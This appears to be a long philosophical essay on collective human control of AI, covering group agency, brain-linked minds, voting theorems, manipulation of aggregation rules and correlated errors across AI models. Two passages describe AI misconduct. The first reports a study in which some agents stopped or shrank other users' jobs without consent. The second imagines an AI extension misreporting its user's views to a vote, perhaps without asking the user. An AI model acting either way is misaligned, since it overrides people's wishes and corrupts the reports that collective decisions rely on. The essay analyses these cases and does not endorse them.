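In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) denies that group agents exist. She starts from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's theory of how human cooperation evolved. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys coordinate their positions, but each tries to get the prey for itself, and they fight over it after the kill. Early humans had to hunt together or starve, so they learned to pursue a common goal with a partner, each in a known role. About 150,000 years ago, groups had grown too large for everyone to know everyone else, and people began to rely on norms they expected strangers to share. Tomasello sometimes calls such partners a "we", but Spiegel reads this as shorthand for individuals who have synchronized with one another without forming a further agent.

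Spiegel then goes through List and Pettit's three arguments. They claim that describing groups as agents gives simpler explanations and shows patterns that we would otherwise miss. She replies that a simpler description is not evidence of another entity. For example, the laws of thermodynamics are easier to use than statistical mechanics, but we can derive those laws from statistical mechanics.

List and Pettit's second argument is that the theorems show why a group needs a mind of its own. Spiegel thinks they introduce this mind only to rescue a failed aggregation. They could instead say that no group has formed, or relax the conditions until some rule satisfies them.

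The third argument is that we sometimes need to hold a group responsible. US regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, without singling out individuals. Spiegel considers this a practical arrangement that doesn't prove the group exists as an agent, and notes that an employee who knew nothing may lose their job as a result.

Her comparison with thermodynamics is less damaging than she suggests. Physicists can explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its particles and still think the gas really has a temperature. List also claims only provisional support for his conclusion. An AI needs one set of instructions whether the collective is literally an agent or just well synchronized.

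Spiegel's account adds a condition that Musk's proposal might fail. She thinks every group, however much its members disagree, depends on their unanimous wish to belong to it. People who feel pressured into getting an implant may not share that wish.

### Joining minds together

The philosopher Carol Rovane holds that an agent's unity is never simply a biological fact. It comes from effort and will, when someone commits to projects that require thinking and acting from a single point of view. A whole human life can have this unity, but so can a group of people or part of one person's life. On this view, Ana, Ben and Carla could form one agent without any implants if they committed themselves to running the power grid and reasoned about it as one. Musk might answer that linked brains would be something new, unlike the committees that the philosophers above describe. But on Rovane's view, even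 if the three shared every sensation, they would still be three agents if they had no common project.

Philosophers writing about hive minds consider much closer connections. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by John Danaher and Steve Petersen, argues that technology might one day bind people into a shared mind, and that this could be a good way to live. About 200 million nerve fibers connect the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, the patient's two hands sometimes act as if they had different intentions. This gives some support to the idea that cutting connections can partly divide a mind, and that building connections between people might join their minds.

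But a physical link doesn't always have this effect. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains, and each can reportedly sense some of what the other sees and feels. They are still two people with different tastes. Laboratory links between brains have carried only simple signals, so nobody knows what a much wider link would do to two adults who had grown up apart.

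If it did fuse them, there would be no separate judgments left to combine, but also no separate people in control. Rovane thinks that when a group achieves this kind of unity, its members typically can't keep it across their own whole lives. List says that your cerebellum helps you move, but you are the one who acts, and that the action would still be yours even if a system that was itself an agent took over the cerebellum's job. In a fused mind, Ana would be like that replacement cerebellum, contributing to what the mind did without being the one who decided it.

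A fused mind would also be a new and very powerful being, made partly of AI, and it might want something that none of its members wanted before they joined. Everyone outside it would have to ask whether it was safe, which is the question Musk hoped to settle by merging with AI.

Musk could avoid this by leaving people as separate agents. List and Pettit want group agents to leave their members separate and to avoid dominating them. A partial merger might also work, in which Ana joined only her thinking about AI to the collective. She could then look at the collective's decisions from outside and object to them. But people who can object can also disagree with each other, so the population would again need an aggregation rule.

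### Billions of separate powers

The alternative is for each person to control their own AI separately, without forming a single agent. This is the other half of Musk's case, which rests on Urban's argument that many equal powers check one another. A dictator would have to defeat everyone else and their AI extensions. This is a good argument against conquest, which takes time and gives other people a chance to resist. It is weaker against acts that one person can complete before anyone notices.

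Suppose each of a billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance, over some period, of using their AI to cause a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody does is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 63%. For eight billion people, it is 99.97%. To keep the total risk below 1% among eight billion people, each person's chance would have to be less than about one in 800 billion.

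The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take an action alone, even if they all mean well. The action happens if just one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the decision falls to whoever most overestimates its benefits.

Suppose the microbe that might clean the oceans has a true value of −1 on some scale, and Ana, Ben and Carla each estimate that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the microbe would do good. The table shows how often they would release it, and how often they would release a beneficial microbe with a true value of +1, depending on how many of them have to agree.

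| People who must agree | Harmful microbe released | Beneficial microbe released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 7% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |

Separate control, the first row, becomes more dangerous as the population grows. With 20 people, the chance that someone releases the harmful microbe is about 97%. Even if a person would need an error of six standard deviations to miss the harm, one person in a billion would still make such an error, so the chance of a release among a billion people would again be about 63%. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position hold back, for example by consulting the others or going along with the majority. That helps with honest mistakes but not with malicious people, who have no reason to hold back.

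These figures leave out the checks people could place on one another. If other people's AI extensions stopped 99% of the attempts, the risk would fall from 63% to about 1% for a billion people, and would be about 8% for eight billion. How many attempts they could stop depends on whether defense is easier than attack. There may be time to respond to a hacker who breaks into a bank, but perhaps not to a microbe that reproduces in the ocean. Checks also require monitoring, and people may not want billions of AI systems watching them.

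The calculation also assumes that AI extensions fail independently. If most of them run on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. Catastrophic attempts might then happen at the same time instead of one by one, and the extensions meant to stop them would have the same flaw.

### Separate AI agents against one shared agent

Mutual checks also require AI agents that serve different people to coordinate well enough to act. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well they coordinate on everyday tasks. They compared one agent that served all the users (a coordinator) with teams in which every user had their own agent, and ran most teams both with and without a way to send messages. They used five AI models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In each setting the users needed something that was in short supply:

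- Researchers shared a budget of tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million output tokens, and the budget was 100 million.
- Programmers had to fix and merge code before a deadline, with one or two machines to test it.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full, so somebody had to move a routine patient.
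- Groups of friends or colleagues ordered food, reserved restaurants or booked trips together, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

These are the main results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

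| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The separate agents in this table could message each other. Without messages, teams in the token-budget setting reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the group bookings, a coordinator honored the special request about twice as often as a team whose agents could message each other.

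Agents were less likely to act in larger teams, which is the most worrying result for mutual checks. In the token-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only cause. But if an AI extension leaves a problem to fifteen others, billions of extensions may not provide much of a check.

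Agents built on GPT and Qwen models interfered too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. So the group could do better when some people's agents overrode other people's wishes, which someone with their own AI extension would not expect.

Better communication didn't reliably help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them (81% against 70% in comparable runs), partly because they could still read shared patient notes. In 80% of the cases where information about a patient arrived in several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the team still hadn't made the appointment. In the group bookings, users' agents nearly always sent the special request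 to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the request in view when it committed only 47% to 67% of the time. A faster link would help when messages arrive late, but not when agents have the facts and don't act on them.

Similar agents can also interfere with each other because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that shared the same record and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of Sol agents completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent also received a different number, 6.00 when they received no number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The total number of requests for option A was nearly the same whether the numbers were different or identical, so the difference in jobs completed came from how the agents divided themselves within each group.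 Different numbers probably helped because they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to make different choices. Gemini agents also did best with different numbers, but Haiku agents chose A every time. Urban hoped that many AI systems would have varied goals. Their users' goals may well vary, but the systems could still make the same choices at the same moment.

*Worse Together* doesn't show that separate agents must fail. The experiments involved at most 52 agents, and the researchers wrote the scenarios to create conflicts over scarce resources. Some simple changes also let the teams outperform the coordinator. In the token-budget setting, teams of four and eight did so after Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5.

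The coordinator judged whose job mattered most from what the users told it. The users didn't vote on this, so they didn't control the system jointly either. The researchers scored the result with values they had assigned themselves, and different values could favor a different allocation. The successful teams relied on a similar choice, because somebody had to write the shared instructions or tell the lead what to maximize. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a system may have no lead if it arises on its own. Billions of people with separate AI extensions would first have to agree on a lead and on what it should do.

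## Who chooses the decision procedure and how members can exploit it

Billions of people would need a procedure for agreeing before they could agree on a lead or anything else, and the choice of procedure can by itself determine the outcome. In the power grid example, the AI deploys the system if Ana, Ben and Carla vote on the reasons, but not if they vote on the conclusion. Someone who knew their views and could choose the procedure could therefore choose the result without changing anyone's vote.

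### What somebody has to settle before the first vote

Somebody has to decide whose views count, how the AI finds out what those views are, and which rule combines them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. Somebody also has to decide which questions the AI asks members and in what order.

If people who decline an implant have no standing, a minority controls AI for everyone. If they vote by some slower method, they could still lose most of their influence. Suppose 500 million people use implants to answer every question the collective considers, while the other 7.5 billion each have time for one question in a hundred. On average, each question then gets 500 million votes from people with implants and about 75 million from everyone else, so 6% of the population casts 87% of the votes. Proxies could vote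 on behalf of people without implants, as Baum suggests for future generations, but somebody would have to choose them.

Who has standing may determine whether the collective should exist at all. Baum cites a 2016 poll in which a majority of Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing humans. If everybody votes on Musk's plan, they may reject it, whereas people with implants would probably keep it if only they could vote. Excluding children matters too, because those under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's population. If AI extensions had their own votes, people could gain votes by copying their extensions.

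An implant would have difficulty measuring people's values because people don't have one fixed set of them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people care about the future compared with the present. The discount rates in these studies ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6% a year, a harm 50 years from now counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of this variation came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from the method of measurement. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI would conclude that she wants speed if it watched her drive, but that she wants to save energy if it asked her.

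Besides the problems in the theorems, aggregation has to deal with values that some people refuse to trade for anything. One person may think nobody should ever be free to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI that measured how strongly they felt might find two conflicting infinite values. It could cap both, but would then misrepresent both people.

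Many of these choices have several reasonable answers, which lets designers cheat. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes designers who work out which defensible option will produce the result they want, then defend it on principle. An outsider would struggle to distinguish them from designers who chose that option because they thought it was right.

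### Voting on how to vote

If people voted on these matters, that vote would also need a procedure, including a rule for who can vote. When men voted to let women vote, women could not take part in that vote. Baum argues that designers can't just "let the AI figure it out" for the same reason, since the AI would need some initial definition of whose views to consult and how.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on which rule to use for the power grid. Ana wants the AI to deploy the system, so she prefers the premise-based rule. Ben and Carla prefer the conclusion-based rule. If a majority decides, the conclusion-based rule wins and the AI leaves the system off. But if the premise-based rule is already in place and any change needs unanimous consent, Ana can keep it, and the AI deploys the system. They would have to vote on whether to require a majority or unanimous consent, but that vote would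 also need a rule, and this could continue forever.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962, asking "How is the rule itself chosen?" Barbera and Jackson (2000) say in *Choosing How to Choose* that Buchanan and Tullock then avoided it by concentrating on decisions that have everyone's consent. Unanimous consent would end the regress, since nobody would have grounds to object. But eight billion people are very unlikely to agree on a rule, and until they did, the existing arrangement would remain.

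### Rules that survive a vote

Barbera and Jackson instead ask which rules would last. They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under that rule to replace it.

In their model, people vote on proposals to change something, and a proposal passes if at least *s* of them support it. When they choose *s*, they don't know what the proposals will be, but each person *i* knows their own probability *pᵢ* of supporting one. Everybody wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. Person *i*'s chance of this is:

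*pᵢ* × (chance that at least *s* − 1 others support the change) + (1 − *pᵢ*) × (chance that at most *s* − 1 others support it)

Suppose five people have to decide how many votes it should take to let AI do something new. Three are enthusiasts, who each expect to support 80% of proposals. One is a moderate, who expects to support two-thirds, and one is a skeptic, who expects to support half. If their opinions are independent, the formula gives these chances of being on the winning side:

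| Votes needed | Each enthusiast | Moderate | Skeptic | What they could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 66.8% | 50.1% | Any one of them raises it to 2. |
| 2 | 81.1% | 68.3% | 51.9% | The moderate and the skeptic raise it to 3. |
| 3 | 80.8% | 72.8% | 59.6% | The enthusiasts lower it to 2. |
| 4 | 66.9% | 71.7% | 71.3% | The enthusiasts and the moderate lower it to 3. |
| 5 | 37.1% | 50.4% | 67.1% | All five lower it to 4. |

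None of the five rules is self-stable. Once the group reaches a threshold of two or three, it can switch between those thresholds indefinitely without anyone changing their mind.

A separate rule for changing the rules solves this. If ordinary proposals need three votes but a new threshold needs four, the enthusiasts are one vote short and the threshold stays at three. Barbera and Jackson prove that some self-stable combination of this kind always exists, and call it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same rule for both purposes. In their California example, school bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but half the voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%.

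Their theory can allow several stable rules, and it doesn't identify the best one. The same five people could require two votes for ordinary proposals and three to change that threshold, and this would be just as stable. Which combination they ended up with would depend on where they started.

The five also have to choose the threshold before they know which side of the next decision they will be on. Suppose a proposal needs three votes and they have already made up their minds. Changing the threshold then can't change the result. If three or more support the proposal, they can pass it and stop the threshold from being raised. If fewer do, they don't have the votes to lower the threshold.

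### Rules that choose themselves

A stricter test of a rule is whether people who used it to choose among several rules, including itself, would choose it. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls a rule that passes this test self-selective.

For the 23 voters whose rankings formed a cycle, C won under the Borda count, A under instant runoff, and B under ranked pairs. Koray and Slinko (2008) explain in *Self-selective social choice functions* that people who know one another's preferences can rank the rules by their results. A voter who wants C will therefore want the Borda count.

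If the 23 use the Borda count to choose among all three rules, the Borda count wins, for the same reason that C won. But instant runoff also wins if they use instant runoff, and ranked pairs wins if they use ranked pairs, so they learn nothing new by voting on the rules.

If they compare only two rules at a time, each rule leads them to a rival:

- A majority prefers B to C, so the Borda count selects ranked pairs over itself.
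- A majority prefers A to B, so ranked pairs selects instant runoff over itself.
- A majority prefers C to A, so instant runoff selects the Borda count over itself.

Koray considers rules that choose an option whenever everybody ranks it first and that don't favor any option because of its name. Koray proves that such a rule always selects itself, whatever the rival rules and the rankings, if and only if it is a dictatorship. A dictator would choose dictatorship because no other rule could produce a result the dictator likes better.

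This test is very demanding, and a rule could fail it and still work well. Barbera and Jackson set a weaker test, in which a self-stable rule only has to avoid being beaten once it is in place. That is a realistic aim for an augmented population. But a rule can be self-stable because its opponents are a few votes short, so its survival doesn't show that people would have chosen it.

### A council to settle the rules

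*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than Musk to describing joint control in practice. Bachmann and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to have a say at every stage of its development, starting with whether anyone should build it. People could also help choose its training data, its objectives, the values it follows and the tests it must pass. Some groups may deserve more weight at some stages than at others. Bachmann and colleagues want people to settle such "meta-governance questions" democratically, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice.

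This doesn't end the regress, because somebody has to choose the council's members, its experts and its voting rule. The proposal also doesn't settle who the affected people are. Its model treats an AI system as a function of their preferences, much as Musk did. It doesn't count the preferences of the company that builds the system, because that company ultimately decides what the function is, and so for now the regress stops with the company.

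A council could still be better than leaving everything to the company. Its members would have to defend their choices to one another, and they could set the weights before they knew which decisions were coming. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest checking what an AI system does against what it would have done if it had ignored everyone's preferences. If people prefer the result that ignores their preferences, something has gone wrong. The usual test of equal treatment can miss this, because a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally.

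### How Ben can block deployment

Once a procedure is in place, members can manipulate it, which means misreporting their own judgments to move the collective result towards what they want. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla use the premise-based rule and the AI is about to deploy the system. Ben thinks the system is safe but opposes deploying it. If he reports that it is unsafe, he and Carla, who does think it unsafe, outvote Ana on safety, and the AI doesn't deploy it. Carla could get the same result by denying that the system is beneficial.

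Ben doesn't need to know how the others will vote. List explains that people who care mainly about the conclusion do best to accept every reason if they want the conclusion and reject every reason if they don't. If everyone does this, the premise-based rule always gives the same decision as the conclusion-based rule.

The premise-based rule would then lose its main advantage, because the collective's reasons would no longer reflect what most members believe. If Ben and Carla both reject both reasons, the collective judges the system neither safe nor beneficial, although two of the three members believe it is safe and two believe it is beneficial. An AI that relied on these judgments might spend money repairing a system that most members consider safe.

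Under the conclusion-based rule, members can't gain by lying, because they cast only one yes-or-no vote and an honest vote always serves them best. They would also have no reason to lie under the premise-based rule if they cared more about the reasons than the conclusion. List suggests that public discussion might encourage this attitude, and notes that a liar in a discussion also risks exposure, but treats this as speculation.

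### Why better rules don't prevent manipulation

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, is the best-known result about manipulation. It covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If at least three options can win, every such rule except dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their ranking.

Under the Borda count, the 23 voters give C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Nine of them rank B first, C second and A last. If two of the nine falsely rank A second and C last, C drops to 23 points and A rises to 22, so B wins with 24 and all nine get their favorite. But if five or more of them do this, A wins, which is the worst result for all nine.

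Dietrich and List extend the analysis to estimates of connected quantities. A person has an opportunity to manipulate if the group's estimate of a quantity differs from theirs and they could move it closer to their own by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Averages are easy to manipulate. The three economists estimate output per worker at 116, 87 and 106 thousand euros, so the average is 103 thousand. If Expert 2 reports 39 thousand instead of 87 thousand, the average becomes exactly 87 thousand.

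Medians are harder to manipulate this way. The median of the three estimates is 106, and Expert 2 can't lower it by going from 87 to 39. But medians can contradict one another, and a group that fixes the contradiction gives its members a new way to manipulate the result. Suppose the economists calculate GDP by multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers. They get 2,756 billion euros, which Expert 2 thinks is too low. If Expert 2 claims that output per worker is 120 thousand, the median rises to 116 thousand and GDP to 3,016 billion. In Expert 2's view, this makes the estimate of GDP more accurate but the estimate of output per worker less accurate.

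Dietrich and List prove in Theorem 2 that a rule that works for every combination of consistent estimates can be immune to manipulation only if it meets issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. These two conditions looked easiest to give up when the problem was consistency. Without issuewise independence, people can lie about one question to influence another, as Ben does. Averages fail reinforcement monotonicity, which is why exaggeration works on them.

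Theorem 3 follows from this result and their theorem about consistency. If at least three questions are connected as "safe", "beneficial" and "deploy" are, no rule can always give consistent results while also treating people equally, treating opposing views equally and preventing manipulation. The AI can get answers that nobody can manipulate but that may conflict, or consistent answers that someone may have manipulated.

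### Probabilities can be manipulated too

Averaging probabilities seems to avoid this problem, because it never produces a contradiction. If Ana, Ben and Carla are each certain of their views, their average probabilities are two-thirds for "safe", two-thirds for "beneficial" and one-third for both, which are consistent.

*The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) shows that averaging members' probabilities doesn't stop them from lying. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that a system is safe and Ben is 50% sure, so the average is 70%. Ben can lower it to his own 50% by reporting 10%. If Ana responds by reporting 100%, the average rises to 55%. Ben can then bring it back to 50% by reporting 0%, and Ana can't raise it again because she is already reporting the maximum. The AI receives two reports of complete certainty in opposite directions, although Ana is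 only fairly confident and Ben has no idea.

Their theorem applies whenever a group assigns probabilities to more than one proposition and its negation. If nobody can manipulate the rule, and the group adopts any set of probabilities that all its members share, then the rule is a dictatorship. The proof has three main steps:

1. If nobody can manipulate the rule, the group's probability for each proposition depends only on the members' probabilities for that proposition.
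2. The only rules that do this and also respect a consensus are weighted averages.
3. If a member with some but not all of the weight changes their report to match the average, the average moves. That creates an opportunity to manipulate, so one person must have all the weight.

Members can also manipulate rules designed to treat them more equally. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) prove this for rules that make the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible and for rules that make the gap between members' satisfaction as small as possible.

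### Controlling the agenda

Someone who decides which questions people vote on can change the result without lying or even voting. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote between two goals, then between the winner and a third. A majority of them prefers medicine to energy, energy to space, and space to medicine. If they vote on medicine and energy first, medicine wins but then loses to space. The goal introduced last always wins, so the person who arranges the votes can choose any of the three.

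The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in a 1976 model that a person who controls the agenda can lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes. The result holds when policies differ in two or more respects, each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal, and the voters' ideals are not arranged in an unusually symmetrical way.

Something similar can happen when people divide a budget. Suppose Ana cares only about funding for medicine, Ben only about energy and Carla only about space. The current shares are 34%, 33% and 33%. Ana proposes 49% for medicine, 51% for energy and nothing for space, and Ben supports her. She then proposes 98% for medicine, nothing for energy and 2% for space. Carla supports this because 2% is better than nothing. After two majority votes, almost the whole budget goes to medicine.

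The wording of a list of questions can have the same effect on judgments. Under the Hamming distance, Ana's, Ben's and Carla's views tied, and counting disagreements about deployment twice ruled out Ana's. Somebody could cause that double counting by adding "Should the old system keep running?", which rephrases the deployment question. The AI would then leave the new system off. If somebody instead added rephrased versions of the safety and benefit questions, Ana's view would win and the AI would deploy the new system. All three people answer every question honestly in both cases.

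Slavkovik notes that impossibility theorems apply to agenda setters as well as voters. For example, Dietrich proved in 2016 that, for nearly every set of connected questions, a rule is a dictatorship if it settles each question independently of the others and respects every consensus, including implicit ones. A rule must meet both conditions to be fully protected against people who add or remove questions.

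### Would smarter people manipulate more?

These theorems show when people can gain by lying, but not how many will lie. Dietrich and List point out that the number depends on how much people know about one another's judgments and whether they care about being truthful.

Ben's lie requires no intelligence, since he only has to reject every reason for something he opposes. The nine voters who wanted B need more skill, because two or three of them have to lie while the rest stay honest. Ordinary voters would find that hard to arrange, but AI extensions that could predict the vote and coordinate in a second might not.

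Computational difficulty offers some protection against manipulation. Botan and colleagues prove that, for a rule that minimizes the gap in satisfaction, finding a manipulation is very hard in general. But they also show how to tackle the problem with existing software, and difficulty in the hardest cases doesn't guarantee difficulty in the actual one. People with powerful AI systems would find manipulations more easily than people without them.

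A large population offers more protection, at least against individuals. If one person among eight billion changes their reported probability from 50% to 0%, the average moves by less than one ten-billionth, so hardly anyone would bother. But a company whose AI extensions gave the same advice to a billion users could move the average by several percentage points.

The bigger difficulty is that an AI extension is supposed to act on its user's will. If Ben wants the AI to leave the system off, a loyal extension has a good reason to report that he thinks it is unsafe, perhaps without asking him. Designers could require extensions to report honestly, but that rule would override users' wishes, and somebody would have to choose and enforce it.

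Intelligence also helps people defend themselves. Ben would reject Ana's first budget proposal if he foresaw the second, and a good AI extension might warn him. So smarter members would probably be harder to lead through a series of votes but better at coordinating lies. Members with weaker AI extensions or none would be most at risk.

### Reading judgments directly from the brain

If an implant could read what Ben believes, he couldn't pretend to think the system is unsafe. That would prevent the manipulation these theorems describe, but not the contradictions, which arise even when everybody is honest.

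If an implant read people's judgments, somebody would still have to decide which brain signals counted as a judgment. The environmentalist who drives fast may have one response when she thinks about the climate and another when she is late for work, and the implant's designer would have to choose between them. A person could also try to change what the implant would detect. If Ben wanted to block deployment, he could read only about accidents until he sincerely believed that the system was dangerous.

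Other people could also try to change what the AI acts on. Baum lists hacking, disinformation, forced "re-education" and inputs that exploit weaknesses in an AI's pattern recognition. The more reliably an AI acted on what was in people's heads, the more others would gain by changing it. In an extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and another country kills the first country's population so that the AI will follow its own people's values instead.

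People also change one another's minds with good arguments, so designers would need a standard for telling acceptable influence from manipulation. Baum argues that they can't get this standard from the collective's values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

Accurate mind reading could make some decisions worse. When the power grid system also has to be affordable, the premise-based rule makes the AI deploy it although Ana, Ben and Carla all oppose deployment. Any one of them could prevent this by falsely rejecting a condition they accept, but not if the AI read their judgments directly from their brains.

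## Whether linked brains and larger groups judge better

A supporter of joint control could accept all these problems and still argue that billions of people voting together will usually be right, which would be a good reason to let them steer AI. Condorcet published a famous mathematical argument for this claim about voting in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on whether the power grid system is safe. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by Ana doesn't make a mistake by Ben any more likely. The majority is right if all three of them are right or if exactly two are:

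0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, which is only slightly better. A majority of 101 such people is right about 98% of the time, and with 1,001 people the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion. List compares each voter to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ten tosses may well produce more tails than heads, but a thousand almost never will.

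Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, given these conditions. But if each person is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less accurate. For example, if each person is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

The theorem favors majority voting over stricter rules. If ten people who are each right 60% of the time all had to agree that a system was safe before approving it, they would approve a safe one only 0.6% of the time. They would almost never approve a dangerous one, but rejecting every system would also prevent that mistake.

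Crowds can also be good at estimating quantities. Dietrich and List describe how the statistician Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at an English fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.75% above the true weight of 1,198 pounds.

Their Theorem 4 extends Condorcet's result to estimates like these and to any number of connected questions. It assumes that people judge independently and are all equally good at it. On every question, each person must also have a less than 50% chance of guessing too low and a less than 50% chance of guessing too high. This is a weak requirement. Suppose people have to say how many backup generators a city needs, and each has a 10% chance of giving the right number, a 45% chance of going too low and a 45% chance of going too high. In a large enough group, the median is almost certain to be exactly right, even though about nine in ten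 people are wrong.

Accuracy on this scale would also remove inconsistency on factual questions. True answers can't contradict each other, so a population that gets every answer right could keep majority voting. But this works only if people are usually right about conclusions as well as reasons, and if their errors are independent.

### When everyone asks the same AI

People rarely make independent errors, because they talk to each other and read the same reports. Augmented humans might also get advice from the same AI.

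Dietrich and List's Theorem 5 allows for shared influences by treating them as part of the situation people are in. Some situations can be misleading, so a person's chance of being right can be above 50% in one situation and below it in another. The theorem requires only that people *tend* to be competent, which means that a 70% chance of being right, for example, must be at least as common as a 30% chance. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches certainty only if no situation is misleading.

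Suppose everyone consults the same AI model before voting. On nine questions out of ten its advice is good, and each person has a 62.5% chance of being right. On the tenth its advice is misleading, and each person's chance falls to 37.5%. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall (0.9 × 62.5% + 0.1 × 37.5%), as in Condorcet's case. The last column shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of voters | Independent errors | One shared AI model |
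|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | 90% |

The shared AI makes hardly any difference to a group of three, but in a group of eight billion the majority is right whenever the AI's advice is good and wrong whenever it isn't. The population would get about 100 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Nobody could identify those questions from the vote count, because about 62.5% of people vote for the majority answer whether the advice is good or bad.

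The shared AI could still be worth having. On a technical question where unaided people would each be right only 45% of the time, a huge independent vote would almost always be wrong, so a vote that was right 90% of the time would be a great improvement. But the improvement would come from the AI. In a population this large, the majority follows the AI's advice every time, even though more than a third of voters don't, so the vote can't serve as a check on the AI.

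Very little shared error is enough to cause this. The correlation between two people's errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both people always fail at the same time. In this example, the correlation between any two voters' errors is only about 0.02.

### Different AI models make the same mistakes

Members could try to restore their independence by using AI models from different companies. This helps less than one might expect.

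In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli calculated that a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. The actual vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

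A formula from survey statistics converts such results into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models had a *ρ* of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. Panels of ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes, but this estimate is rough because Kohli simulated the panels from pooled answers.

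*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

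Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two AI answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. However many such models a population used, together they would be worth at most 1.8 independent votes.

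Hossain and colleagues then built a panel of eleven models that included five weaker ones, whose errors were different. This raised the number of independent votes to 3.8 but didn't reliably improve accuracy. On the original questions, the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the weaker models made more mistakes. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). A population that wanted diverse AI advice might therefore have to accept worse advice on some questions.

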